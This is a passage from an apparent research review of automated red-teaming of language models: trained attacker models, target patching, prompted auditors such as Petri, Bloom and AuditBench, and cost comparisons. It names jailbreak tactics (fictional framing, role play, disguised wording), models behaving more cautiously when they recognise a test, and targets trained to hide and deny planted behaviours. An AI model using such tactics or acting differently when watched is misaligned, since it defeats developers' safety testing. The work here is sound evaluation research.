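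They also tried to make the attacks more varied with an entropy bonus modelled on PISmith's, this time against a fixed GPT-4.1 target. The bonus applied to the first five tokens of each attack, which tend to set its strategy. Without it, the attacker's entropy fell steadily. With a maximum weight of 0.1, embedding distance rose from 0.30 to 0.34 and success fell from 84% to 73%. At 0.15, the bonus overwhelmed the reward and the attacker wrote incoherent text.

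Even at the workable setting, the attacks changed only the type of scenario, from crime novels to documentaries and training courses, and still placed each request inside an invented, innocent-looking one. A second technique, which rescales the updates to keep entropy steady, preserved the attacks' success rate but did not change their variety. These results don't show whether an entropy bonus would work better against a target that is also learning.

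To tell whether co-training helps against mode collapse, we need to compare it with a run in which the target stays fixed. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, added that comparison to his earlier experiment. He trained three attackers from the same seed for 24 updates. One faced a target that he patched after every second update, one faced a frozen target, and one faced a patched target but trained at half the learning rate.

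| Set-up | Spread kept after 12 updates | Spread kept after 24 updates | Success against the original target after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched target | 0.89 | 0.55 | 84% |
| Frozen target | 0.50 | 0.52 | 67% |
| Patched target, half learning rate | 1.00 | 0.71 | 53% |

Patching delayed the narrowing but didn't prevent it. Retention first fell below 0.75 at update 16 with patching and at update 10 without it, and the two attackers ended up about equally narrow.

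The length of the delay is uncertain because Tava ran each set-up only once. The first two attackers had identical settings until the first patch, yet their retention already differed after two updates, at 0.92 and 1.07. The attacker facing the frozen target also made two abnormally large updates at the start, which may have made it narrow sooner. There is stronger evidence that patching does not prevent narrowing, because the three co-trained attackers in Tava's earlier study also ended narrow.

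The likely reason is that his patches hardly reduced the reward. In the last four updates, 57–65% of attacks succeeded against the patched target and 51–67% against the frozen one. Each patch took only about 12 optimiser steps. From the eighth round on, the patched target favoured the refusal more strongly than the original did on every training pair checked, but the attacker's next attacks still succeeded.

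Tava also tested more directly whether patches make old attacks useless. An attack that resembled an earlier success on the same request was about 13 percentage points more likely to work than other attacks. If patching had this effect, the advantage should shrink immediately after each patch. It was 14.1 points just after a patch and 12.7 points otherwise, a difference well within the noise. Late in training, more than 80% of the attacks opened with the same four words. Those attacks worked 62% of the time and the others 52%, so the attacker had largely stopped using alternatives that still worked about half the time.

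Yun and colleagues patched much more heavily, using 200 updates on all the prompts found so far. Patches made the same way from the GFlowNet's prompts blocked 98% of the GFlowNet's own attacks. Tava's experiment therefore shows that light patching fails to keep an attacker varied, but it doesn't show what heavy patching would do without resets.

Some evidence also supports co-training. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) presents Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both attacker and target. Its attacks remained highly varied in wording and meaning throughout training, while those of an attacker trained alone became less varied. Because the two roles share weights, the target may learn at about the same speed as the attacker, unlike in Tava's set-up.

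It's less clear that this variety made the target safer. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite figures from another group's evaluation, in which the shared jailbreak prompts succeeded 36.6% of the time against Self-RedTeam's target and 39.3% against the original model.

### Patching, resetting or pooling?

Yun and colleagues don't report an experiment that separates the effects of their method's three components. Such an experiment would need at least two more versions of the method.

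The first version would train five fresh attackers in turn against the unpatched target and pool their prompts. Their prompts might vary somewhat by chance, since Tava's earlier runs with identical settings ended with quite different mixtures of families. But in the example with families A, B and C, every attacker trained perfectly against the unpatched target would write C only 0.007% of the time, so restarting would hardly help. The second version would keep the heavy patches but let one attacker continue through all of them. If that attacker moved on to new families after each patch, resets would be unnecessary.

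Pooling preserves attacks that later attackers no longer write, and it keeps the target patched against them. A target patched only with the latest attacks, as in Tava's experiment, might lose its resistance to older ones, and the attacker could then alternate between two families of attacks indefinitely.

Without these tests, the most likely explanation is that heavy patches push each attacker towards a new family, so pooling several narrow attackers produces a broad set. If five attackers each write attacks from one family, and no two share a family, each attacker's effective number of families is one, while a pool with equal shares has five. Tava's retention measure covers only the current attacker, so it would not capture that breadth. His narrow attackers are therefore compatible with Yun and colleagues' broad pool.

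The pool should also be balanced, which can be done by taking equal numbers of prompts from each round. If the first attacker saved 10,000 prompts and the fifth saved 100, a model that imitated the whole pool would write prompts from the fifth attacker's family less than 1% of the time.

### Patching without access to the target

Active Attacks needs a copy of the target that the tester can retrain. Developers have one, as does anyone testing a model with public weights, but a tester who can only send prompts to a commercial model does not.

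Even when only a copy of the target is patched, attacks found on the patched versions count as failures of the original only if they also work on it. On average, 89% of the attacks from Yun and colleagues' pooled method did, compared with 97% of the GFlowNet's. But the first of the five attackers trained on the original target, and its prompts may raise the average. If they made up a fifth of the pool and worked 97% of the time, the other prompts worked about 87% of the time. If they made up four fifths, the others worked about 58% of the time. Some later attacks might also exploit faults that the patches introduced. Scoring each round's prompts separately on the original would settle this with little extra work.

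An outside tester could instead run the method on a small open model and try the attacks on the real target. Yun and colleagues used prompts found on the smallest Qwen model to patch nine other open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Each patched model resisted at least 97% of the combined attacks from all six methods, so developers may be able to patch large models with less compute by finding the attacks on a small one.

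This is less encouraging for testers, because many of the attacks seem to have been weak against larger models already. A patch with prompts from one of the weak attackers changed the small Qwen model very little. After it, that model resisted 49% of the attacks and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma resisted 89%. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes an attacker that OpenAI trained through self-play, also reports that attacks found against one target often carried over poorly to others. Testing on a stand-in model can therefore suggest attacks to try, but it will miss weaknesses that only the real target has.

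The tester could also imitate a patch by training a small classifier on the attacks already found and setting the reward to zero whenever it matches a new attack to them. This would lower the reward for old attacks without changing the target, much like a novelty bonus with a learned measure of similarity. It would be a cruder test than a real patch, because the classifier would group attacks by how similar their prompts look rather than by whether the same patch stops them.

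## How varied are the tests written by a prompted frontier auditor?

A prompted auditor's weights never change, but its audits may have had little variety to begin with. Two of its audits can differ for three reasons: people gave it different instructions, it made different random choices while following the same instructions, or someone fed the results of one audit into the next.

Most of the variety in published audits has come from the instructions. Running the same instructions many times adds less variety than one might expect from the number of runs, because models trained to follow instructions tend to repeat a few answers. Asking a model for a long list of different ideas in a single call produces much more variety, though most of the evidence for this comes from tasks far simpler than an audit.

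### Seeds that people write

A separate copy of Petri's auditor handles each seed, and the copies run in parallel, so none has access to the others' attempts. Anything an auditor learns from a failure is lost when its audit ends.

When Anthropic first released Petri, it ran each of the 111 seeds once with each of five auditor models, for 555 conversations per target. For Petri 2.0, it used 181 seeds and two auditor models, or 362 conversations. No auditor ran the same seed twice against the same target in either evaluation, so the variety came from the seeds and the choice of auditors. Anthropic warns that a target's average score also depends on how many of the seeds could plausibly provoke the behaviour being scored, a number it calls largely arbitrary.

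Anthropic has people write the seeds because it found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, though good at turning one seed into several similar ones. That finding dates from October 2025 and may not hold for the stronger models released since. For Petri 2.0, the researchers spent most of their time listing possible behaviours and situations, drawing on real incidents and other safety research. They wrote rough seeds, dropped the redundant ones, tried the rest on a few models, and rewrote them after reading the transcripts. Earlier runs therefore improve Petri's seeds only through a person's edits.

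Anthropic found that when seeds were loosely written, the auditor mostly filled the gaps with unrealistic details. The researchers fixed this by adding background and specific, varied names and places to the seeds.

The auditor's wording is also repetitive. Anthropic compared messages the auditor wrote as a user with messages from real people in a public chat dataset. The auditor used "curious" 233 times as often and "genuine" 183 times as often, and it asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. This could reduce coverage even if the seeds are varied. Many capable models behave more cautiously when they recognise a test, so if a target recognises the auditor's style, all 181 scenarios may miss bad behaviour for the same reason. Petri 2.0 added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting. Together, the classifier and the revised seeds produced a median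 47% drop in how often Claude models remarked that they were being tested.

### Scenarios that a model writes

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a second Anthropic tool, in which a model invents the scenarios. The researcher describes one behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions, and can add example transcripts. One model analyses the behaviour, then writes a set of scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and a system prompt for the target. An agent plays out the scenarios, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 on how strongly the behaviour appeared. Gupta and colleagues recommend Petri for finding unexpected behaviour and Bloom for measuring how common a known behaviour is. Anthropic has since built Bloom into the third version of Petri.

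Bloom has a diversity setting. If a researcher asks for 50 scenarios at a setting of 0.2, the model writes ten distinct scenarios and four altered copies of each. Gupta and colleagues varied the setting and had another model rate the variety of each finished set. The ratings rose with the setting, which confirms that it works. But the rating model was given only the scenarios in the set, so it could not detect a kind of situation missing from all of them.

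The choice of model affects the tests more than extra reasoning does. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote 100 political questions for a test of bias. When the researchers used GPT-5 instead, or let the model search the web, most of the questions were neutral. When they included slanted examples, the questions became slanted in both directions. Extra reasoning barely changed the mix. A tester who saw only one of these sets would have little reason to suspect that another model would test something else.

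Whether a failure is found can also depend on which model conducts the conversation. Gupta and colleagues gave the same scenarios to four models and compared ordinary targets with targets instructed to behave oddly. One odd target became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. It scored only about one point above the ordinary target when GPT-5 ran the conversations, but about six points above it when the other models did. More runs with GPT-5 would probably not have helped much.

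Gupta and colleagues also ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Scenarios that nearly always or almost never drew out the behaviour gave similar results each time, and only those with middling scores varied a lot between runs. Repeating an audit is therefore most useful when the first result was ambiguous. A tester looking for new failures would do better to use the remaining runs on new scenarios.

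### Sixteen runs against a hidden behaviour

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted failures in their target models, so they knew which failures there were to find. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. Each behaviour has four versions, one for each combination of two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of training the model to deny it.

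The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's smallest line of models, so a stronger auditor might do better. It questioned the target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then gave ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if a classifier judged that any of the ten matched the real behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each target with each of 13 sets of tools.

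| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts of earlier Petri audits | 30.9% |
| One of three sampling tools, used one input at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling in batches | 51.6% |
| User sampling in batches | 53.2% |
| Text completion in batches | 58.0% |

The investigator has three sampling tools. Prefilling lets it choose the first words of the target's answer, user sampling makes the target write the user's message, and text completion makes the target continue plain text outside a chat. In the batch versions, a second model (again Haiku 4.5) writes 20 or 100 different inputs at once, the target responds to all of them, and the investigator reads the results.

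Running prefilling in batches raised its success rate by about 17 percentage points. One possible reason is the variety of the inputs. Another is the number of answers, since the 25,000-token limit counts only what the investigator writes, and a short request for a batch can return up to 100 answers. Investigators also tended to neglect the one-at-a-time tools, and in two thirds of the runs where they had text completion, they never used it.

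The gains came mostly from targets trained on invented documents about their behaviour. Batch text completion succeeded on these targets more than 80% of the time. On the hardest targets, which had been trained on example conversations and penalised for confessing, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

Success also varied enormously from one behaviour to another:

| Hidden behaviour | Plain chat | With another tool |
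|---|---|---|
| Withholds information when users might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64, with Petri transcripts |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64, with Petri transcripts |
| Sceptical of AI regulation (one of its four targets) | 1 of 16 | 15 of 16, with batch prefilling |

The Petri rows show how earlier results can affect an auditor. The researchers ran Petri about 318 times on each target and gave the investigator the 50 transcripts that the judge scored as most concerning or bizarre. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with plain chat. Half of them used their questions to check ideas from the transcripts, such as whether the target tried to preserve itself, which investigators with plain chat almost never raised. They got better at finding the target that always agreed and worse at finding the one that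 cared about animals. Choosing the 50 most alarming transcripts may have made this worse, because a mild quirk is unlikely to rank among them.

### What the later runs add

An average success rate of 35.5% per run could mean that every run has an independent 35.5% chance on every target, in which case 16 runs would find the behaviour in 99.9% of the targets. It could also mean that the investigator always succeeds on 35.5% of the targets and never on the rest, in which case the last 15 runs would find nothing that the first had missed.

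The behaviours in the table fall between these extremes. One run is nearly always enough to find the behaviour in the target that withholds information about animals. For the target that is sceptical of regulation, a success rate of 1 in 16 would mean a tester needs 11 runs for an even chance of finding the behaviour and 36 for a 90% chance. But 16 runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about 30%.

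Sheshadri and colleagues report the share of runs that succeeded, but they don't plot how the number of planted behaviours found grows with the number of runs. Anthropic's accounts of Petri and Bloom don't plot new findings against the number of runs either. AuditBench reports a success rate for each target with each tool, so the coverage formula given earlier would produce a rough curve if the runs are independent.

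The published counts allow a small comparison between repeating a run and changing the tools. Two runs with plain chat would find the always-agreeing behaviour about 46% of the time, while one run with plain chat and one with Petri transcripts would find it about 74% of the time. For the behaviour about animals, the same change would lower the chance only from 99.6% to 97%. These figures treat the four targets that share a behaviour as equally hard, which they aren't, but the difference is large enough that a tester with a fixed number of runs should probably split them between tools.

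Extra runs create checking work that a benchmark doesn't measure. Sixteen runs produce up to 160 guesses about a target with one planted behaviour, and on a real model somebody has to check them. Following up only the guesses that several runs agree on would reduce this work, but it would discard the scepticism about regulation, which plain chat found once.

### Favourite answers

Running an auditor again helps only if it does something different the second time. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested whether models vary their answers on very simple tasks. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of 200 calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. Five other model families also gave certain answers disproportionately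 often.

Turning up the sampling temperature doesn't solve this. In some tests, GPT-4o favoured one answer so strongly that a 70/30 split between two answers would have required a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

The habit gets stronger during the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Jang and colleagues gave models a target distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B, and measured the total variation distance between the target and the models' answers, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the two to match. For OLMo-2, an open model whose developers published every stage of its training, the distance was 0.24 for the raw model, 0.32 after supervised training on examples, 0.41 after preference training, and 0.44 after final reinforcement learning.

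*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a common explanation, that the people who rate answers for preference training favor familiar text.

A preference for the familiar can't fully explain the habit, because it also grew in Mistral-7B-v0.3, which its developers say had no training of that kind. The model's distance rose from 0.20 in the raw version to 0.45 in the assistant version.

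An audit involves thousands of small choices, so it has more room for chance than a single number does. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to an audit, collecting 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests that real users had sent to chatbots. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word. If auditors behave like this, switching to another company's model will add less variety than a tester would hope.

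In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) think the effect is overstated. Two answers to the same request share a subject and a format, which makes their embeddings similar even if the ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues collected pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition they found is real. Neither group compared the models with people answering the same requests, so it is unknown how much more repetitive the models are than people.

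They also repeated Jiang and colleagues' best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, with 15 newer models and 50 answers from each. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of answers, time as a river and time as a weaver. The new answers made 37 different comparisons, but 80.5% of the answers used the river and 13.6% the weaver. Time was one of the most repetitive of the 12 subjects they tried.

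The rare comparisons came largely from answers that offered several metaphors. The 617 answers that gave only one metaphor contained 11 of the 37 comparisons, and the other 26 appeared only in the 132 answers that gave several. Five of the 15 models wrote most of those 132 answers, so some of the difference may come from the models, but the result suggests that a model can have many ideas that it would almost never choose as its single answer.

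### Asking for a list

Jang and colleagues compared ten ways of prompting GPT-4o to match a target distribution. Eight of them asked for one answer per call, and their average distance from the target was between 0.43 and 0.52. Among these eight, showing the model its earlier answers gave a distance of 0.47, and asking it to reason step by step gave 0.43. The other two methods asked for either a list of answers or the probability of each answer in a single call, and both had a distance of 0.03.

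Showing the model its earlier answers worked poorly for Jang and colleagues, but they wanted answers in set proportions, whereas a tester wants answers that haven't come up before. When they ruled out 42, the model moved to another number, which didn't serve their purpose but would serve a tester's. Listing earlier scenarios in the auditor's prompt, with an instruction to avoid them, might therefore widen coverage by moving the auditor from one favourite scenario to the next. It might also narrow coverage, as the Petri transcripts did, if the auditor treats the list as leads to follow.

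Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, prompts a model for several candidates with a probability for each, and a program then draws from them. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026), for example, used 32 calls with four candidates each to produce 128 answers per question.

The probabilities may not add much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers, on simple questions that have many correct ones. The table gives the share of the correct answers that GPT-4o found:

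| Answers requested | Plain request | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 47% |
| 20 | 67% | 62% |
| 50 | 90% | 84% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 92% |

The plain request did at least as well as the version with probabilities at every list length, except with Llama 8B, a small open model. There, the version with probabilities was slightly ahead on the longer lists, by 98% to 97% at 1,000 answers.

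The auditing studies lack this kind of curve. It climbs quickly and then flattens, with the last 900 answers from GPT-4o adding little more than one percentage point. The researchers could draw it because they knew every correct answer to each question, typically about 16, since a single answer covered about 6% of the total. In an audit the total is unknown, so the same flattening would not show how much the auditor had missed.

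Varying the prompt is another simple remedy. Jang and colleagues used GPT-4o to imitate people answering opinion surveys, and varied the order of the options and the phrasing of the question between calls. This cut the error against real survey results by 21%. Asking for the whole distribution of answers in one call cut it by more than half, from 0.46 to 0.22. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes related methods, including one that has the model write a random string before it answers.

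For an audit, the natural approach is to ask a model for 50 or 100 different seeds in one call and then run each seed separately. However, Anthropic found that models write good variants of a seed but poor seeds from scratch, so a list of 100 could turn out to be ten ideas with ten variants each. Someone should at least sort the list into families before running the audits.

### Learning which tactics to combine

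Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, get variety from a large public collection of material that people wrote, and use earlier results to choose what to try next. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reports that the collection holds about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics for getting a model to comply, so one request and two tactics can be combined in more than 8 trillion ways. An earlier method, WildTeaming, picks a request and some tactics at random and instructs an attacker model to combine them. It therefore reaches only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations and does not use earlier successes to guide its choices.

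Zymet and colleagues at the bank Capital One replaced the random picks with a contextual bandit, a small model that chooses among options and adjusts its predictions based on the results. Theirs has only about 2,200 parameters. It takes the embeddings of a request and a tactic, predicts whether the combination will succeed, and updates after the judge has scored the target's answer. One success also raises its estimate for similar combinations that haven't been tried.

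A bandit that optimized only for success would narrow its attempts for the same reason a trained attacker does. One setting controls how much it narrows, from spreading attempts widely at the cautious end to concentrating on whatever has worked at the aggressive end.

In 10,000 attempts against each of three open models, the bandit more than doubled WildTeaming's success rate and found more distinct requests that worked. The higher success rate probably explains part of the gain in distinct requests, since more successes usually include more distinct ones. Comparing the two methods at an equal number of successes would separate the two effects. Each run took 70 to 120 hours on a GPU, or roughly 25 to 43 seconds per attempt.

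Against Llama-3-70B, the successful attacks fell into 14 groups by subject and nine by tactic. Most used fictional framing, role play, disguised wording or false claims of legitimacy. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker also ended up using fiction, as did most of Tava's successful attacks, so the bandit may have spread its attempts over more subjects than tactics. The bandit also can't choose a tactic that nobody has contributed to the collection.

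A similar selector could choose among Petri's seeds, auditor models and tools, and learn which combinations elicit concerning behavior from a particular target. But it would have much less data to learn from, because Petri 2.0 ran 362 conversations per target and most seeds produce nothing of concern on a well-behaved target. It might see only a few successes before the budget ran out.

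## Which finds more distinct failures for the same cost?

Nobody seems to have compared a trained attacker with a frontier auditor on the same target, with the same budget and the same way of counting failures. But researchers have compared trained attackers with weaker prompted ones, and have published enough training times and success rates to estimate costs roughly. On small open models, sampling an untrained attacker many times may be about as cost-effective as training it. On a commercial model, most of the training cost is the fee for the target's answers, and an attacker that needs retraining for every new target can easily cost more than auditing.

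### Successes, tries and training

In the main experiment of *Stable-GFlowNet*, each attacker got 1,024 tries at Qwen2.5-1.5B. Multiplying the tries by the success rate gives the approximate number of successes, and dividing that by the number of clusters gives the number of successes behind each distinct attack:

| Attacker | Successes | Distinct attacks | Successes per distinct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
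| Few-shot prompting | 26 | 21 | 1.2 |
| PPO | 939 | 3 | 313 |
| PPO with a novelty bonus | 376 | 4 | 94 |
| GFlowNet | 960 | 18 | 54 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 948 | 134 | 7 |

The prompted attacker rarely repeats itself, so it is the best choice if the main expense is having a person read the successes. But it needs about 39 tries for each success, and if the main expense is the tries, the best trained sampler finds six times as many distinct failures. PPO succeeds on more than nine tries in ten, but it finds fewer distinct failures than the prompted attacker, both per try and per success read.

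These counts leave out the prompts tried during training. Each update of the trained sampler used 96 prompts, about two thirds of them new, and training lasted at least 300 updates or so, so the sampler had probably tried some 19,000 prompts before the test began. At its measured success rate, the untrained attacker would get about 490 successes from 19,000 tries. It would match the trained sampler's 134 distinct attacks if a little over a quarter of those successes were new. Four fifths were new in its first 1,024 tries, but repeats get more common as it finds more attacks, so it might or might not reach 134. Some of the trained sampler's training prompts also worked, and its count of 134 leaves them out.

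The judge's mistakes also affect the prompted attacker's count more. If the judge wrongly flagged one in a hundred failed attacks as successes, about ten of the prompted attacker's 26 successes would be false. Most of those would count as distinct, because false successes tend to be scattered. The same error rate would account for about one of the trained sampler's 948 successes.

It is unclear whether prompting finds anything that the trained sampler misses. After the researchers patched the target using the sampler's attacks, few-shot prompting found one distinct attack in 1,024 tries, down from 21. The drop could mean that the sampler had found nearly all the attacks that prompting could find, but every patch also included two public collections of harmful prompts. In similar experiments, the few-shot attacker takes its examples from those same collections, so the patch may have blocked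 its attacks even without the sampler's.

### What the training time bought

Lee and colleagues report how long each method took to train a GPT-2 attacker against Llama-2-7b-chat:

| Method | Training time | What the attacker wrote |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 5 days 7 hours | One harmful prompt, over and over |
| PPO with a novelty bonus | 4 days 7 hours | Varied prompts that never worked |
| GFlowNet stage | 1 day 18 hours | Varied prompts, few of which worked |
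| Refit on the saved prompts | 2 more hours | Varied prompts, 63% of which worked |

The longest training run produced the attacker with the least varied attacks, and the second longest produced nothing a tester could use. The few-shot attacker, which needed no training, succeeded 8% of the time against the same target.

The few-shot attacker also beat the GFlowNet stage alone when the GFlowNet attacker was trained against Gemma-2b-it, both on that target and on nine of the ten models it hadn't trained against. The refit reversed this on every model, but few-shot prompting could also have supplied prompts to refit on. If the GFlowNet stage wrote about 320,000 prompts, the same number of few-shot tries at an 8% success rate would have yielded about 26,000 successes, compared with the 9,021 prompts that the GFlowNet stage saved. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the saved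 prompts had to pass a higher score threshold and a check for natural wording. But an attacker refitted on few-shot successes would have been a baseline that needed little compute.

### One model, before and after training

Padmakumar and colleagues come closest to a fair test of training, because they compare trained and untrained versions of Qwen3-8B. Both versions received the same detailed instructions, which makes the untrained model a stronger baseline than usual. Training raised the success rate 2.5-fold on the goals used in training, but only 1.4-fold on new goals. Another version, trained against a copy of Qwen3-8B, did better on new goals, with a success rate of 37.8% compared with 20.87% for the untrained model, a 1.8-fold gain.

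An untrained attacker can make up a 1.4-fold gap by writing 1.4 times as many attacks, or perhaps fewer, since its successes were slightly more varied. The best attacker trained for three passes of about 15 hours each on 16 graphics processors, or about 720 processor-hours. Assuming a processor costs $3 an hour and an attack costs 0.3 cents, that training costs $2,160 and pays for itself after about 1.8 million attacks on new goals, or about 500,000 on the goals it trained on. A company that tests every new version of its models might run that many attacks, but a one-off tester won't.

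This counts successes, not distinct failures, and it assumes the untrained model could eventually find whatever the trained one finds. Some attacks may be so unlikely for the untrained model that no realistic number of tries would produce them.

### Stronger prompted attackers

A small model with a few examples is a poor substitute for a frontier auditor. *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (2025) reports experiments with much stronger attackers, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper found that these models, which normally refuse harmful requests, have strong and largely unnoticed abilities to get past other models' safeguards. Turning a recent model, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4.1, against a copy of itself was also much more feasible than doing the same with the older GPT-4o.

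If attacking ability grows faster than resistance, as this suggests, the case for training weakens with each generation of models, because a prompted attacker's success rate rises without training. Raising that rate from 2.5% to 25% would cut the number of tries per success from 40 to 4. But the finding covers only success rates, and a stronger model could still use the same few tricks every time. Microsoft's trained 14-billion-parameter attacker settled on crime novels, and a prompted frontier model may well settle on a few themes too.

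### A worked cost

The two approaches spend money in different ways. The cost per distinct failure is

(F + n·c) / D(n) for a trained attacker, and

m·a / D(m) for a prompted auditor.

F is the cost of training, n is the number of tries after training, and c is the cost of each try, including the target's answers and the judge. For the auditor, m is the number of audits and a is the cost of each. D, the number of distinct failures found, grows more and more slowly as the number of tries or audits increases.

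This section assumes round, illustrative prices of $3 an hour for a GPU and, for a frontier model, $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Real prices vary by provider and change often.

I start with the small open target because it is the case with published counts. Yun and colleagues needed almost 24 hours, including the patches, to train attackers of the same size as those in *Stable-GFlowNet*. I therefore assume that each attacker takes one day to train, at $72, and that 1,024 tries take an hour, at $3.

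| Attacker | Cost of training and 1,024 tries | Distinct attacks | Cost per distinct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | $3 | 21 | $0.14 |
| PPO | $75 | 3 | $25 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | $75 | 134 | $0.56 |

The comparison is too favorable to few-shot prompting because the next 21 distinct attacks will cost more to find than the first 21. For $75, the tester could run about 25,600 tries. Prompting would find more distinct attacks for that money if at least one try in 190 produced a new one, and about one in 49 did in the first 1,024 tries.

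The cost comparison changes when the target is well defended. If only one try in 10,000 worked, an untrained attacker would need at least 1.3 million tries, costing about $3,900, to find 134 distinct attacks. A trained attacker would also struggle at first, because a run as long as Tava's would give it only three or four successes to learn from. But if it learned from them, its success rate would rise, while the untrained attacker's would stay the same.

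### When every target needs a new attacker

Auditing costs more per attempt. Suppose an audit runs for 30 turns, and the auditor and the target each write 500 tokens per turn. Both reread the whole conversation at every turn, about 440,000 tokens each over the audit. With frontier models as auditor, target and judge, one audit costs about $5.35, and rereading accounts for more than four fifths of that. Running each of Petri 2.0's 181 seeds once would cost about $970. Discounts for repeated text would lower these prices considerably.

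Training against a frontier target is expensive mainly because of the target's answers. Lee and colleagues' method collects five answers to each new prompt, so 320,000 prompts would need 1.6 million answers. If the target reads 30 tokens and writes 100 each time, those answers would cost about $4,240, compared with $130 for the processor time. Repeating the second stage for another target would cost far less, about $120 for the answers needed to rescore about 9,000 saved prompts and $6 for the two-hour refit.

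| Approach | One target | Ten targets |
|---|---|---|
| Small open targets, new attacker for each | $130 | $1,300 |
| Small open targets, 181 audits of each | $490 | $4,900 |
| Frontier targets, new attacker for each | $4,370 | $43,700 |
| Frontier targets, one attacker refitted for the rest | $4,370 | $5,500 |
| Frontier targets, 181 audits of each | $970 | $9,700 |

On small open targets, retraining the attacker for each target hardly matters, because training costs less than auditing. On frontier targets, training a new attacker for each target costs more than four times as much as the audits. Refitting the attacker instead makes training cheaper than the audits from about the sixth target onward.

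The reversal depends on how many answers training uses. Tava's runs collected one answer to each of 36,864 attacks, which would cost about $100 at the same answer length. An attacker trained that briefly would cost less than the audits even if the tester trained a new one for every target, but it would probably produce a narrow range of attacks, as Tava's did.

The table shows what each approach costs without showing what it finds, and reused attackers find less. On its own target, Stable-GFlowNet's attacker found 6.4 times as many distinct attacks as few-shot prompting. The paper also tried its prompts on four targets it had never trained against:

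| Unseen target | Few-shot prompting | Jailbreak-R1 | Rainbow Teaming | Stable-GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 24 | 31 | 31 | 35 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 30 | 46 | 31 | 52 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 16 | 15 | 37 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 78 | 32 | 69 | 90 |
| Total | 136 | 124 | 147 | 214 |

Stable-GFlowNet's lead over few-shot prompting shrinks to a factor of 1.6 overall. Its counts also varied by 8 to 24 between runs, so its lead on Gemma and gpt-oss could be chance. Jailbreak-R1 is a test of training an attacker once and reusing it, since its developers trained it against eight models so that it would work on others. It found slightly fewer distinct attacks than the untrained attacker, mostly because of its poor result on gpt-oss.

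A refit may work better than plain reuse, but it can only reuse attacks that the attacker wrote while training against the first target. It will miss a weakness that only the new target has, unless one of those attacks happens to exploit it.

### Different kinds of failure

On a simple count, a trained attacker is cheaper, at $0.56 per distinct attack against $5.35 per audit for an auditor. But an audit isn't equivalent to a distinct attack, which is a group of similar prompts that make the target produce forbidden text.

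Auditors look for patterns in a model's behaviour. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three agents that Anthropic uses to help audit its own frontier models, including Claude 4. One investigates a model to uncover a hidden goal, another builds tests for a given behaviour, and the third looks for concerning behaviour. In the paper's illustration of the first agent, it hypothesises that its target recommends bottled water too often, then checks and confirms this. A trained attacker with a content-safety judge would not find that pattern, however varied its prompts, because safety classifiers do not flag recommendations of bottled water.

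Sheshadri and colleagues give the only success rates for hidden behaviours that can be used in this calculation. If an audit at $5.35 succeeded as often as theirs did with plain chat (35.5%), each discovery would cost about $15, plus the time to check the auditor's ten guesses. That is about 27 times the price of a distinct attack from the best sampler, but a tester can't find out whether a model secretly favours one country's interests from any number of harmful prompts.

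A real audit, unlike theirs, may have several behaviours to find or none. If there are none, the cost per discovery is infinite, even though the tester has learned something.

### Training investigators for other failures

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and its collaborators have trained attackers for goals beyond forbidden content. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) trains an attacker, called an investigator, that receives a description of an answer and writes a single prompt meant to draw that answer out of the target. The description can be an exact sentence or a question with a required answer, so the method can look for false beliefs as well as harmful text.

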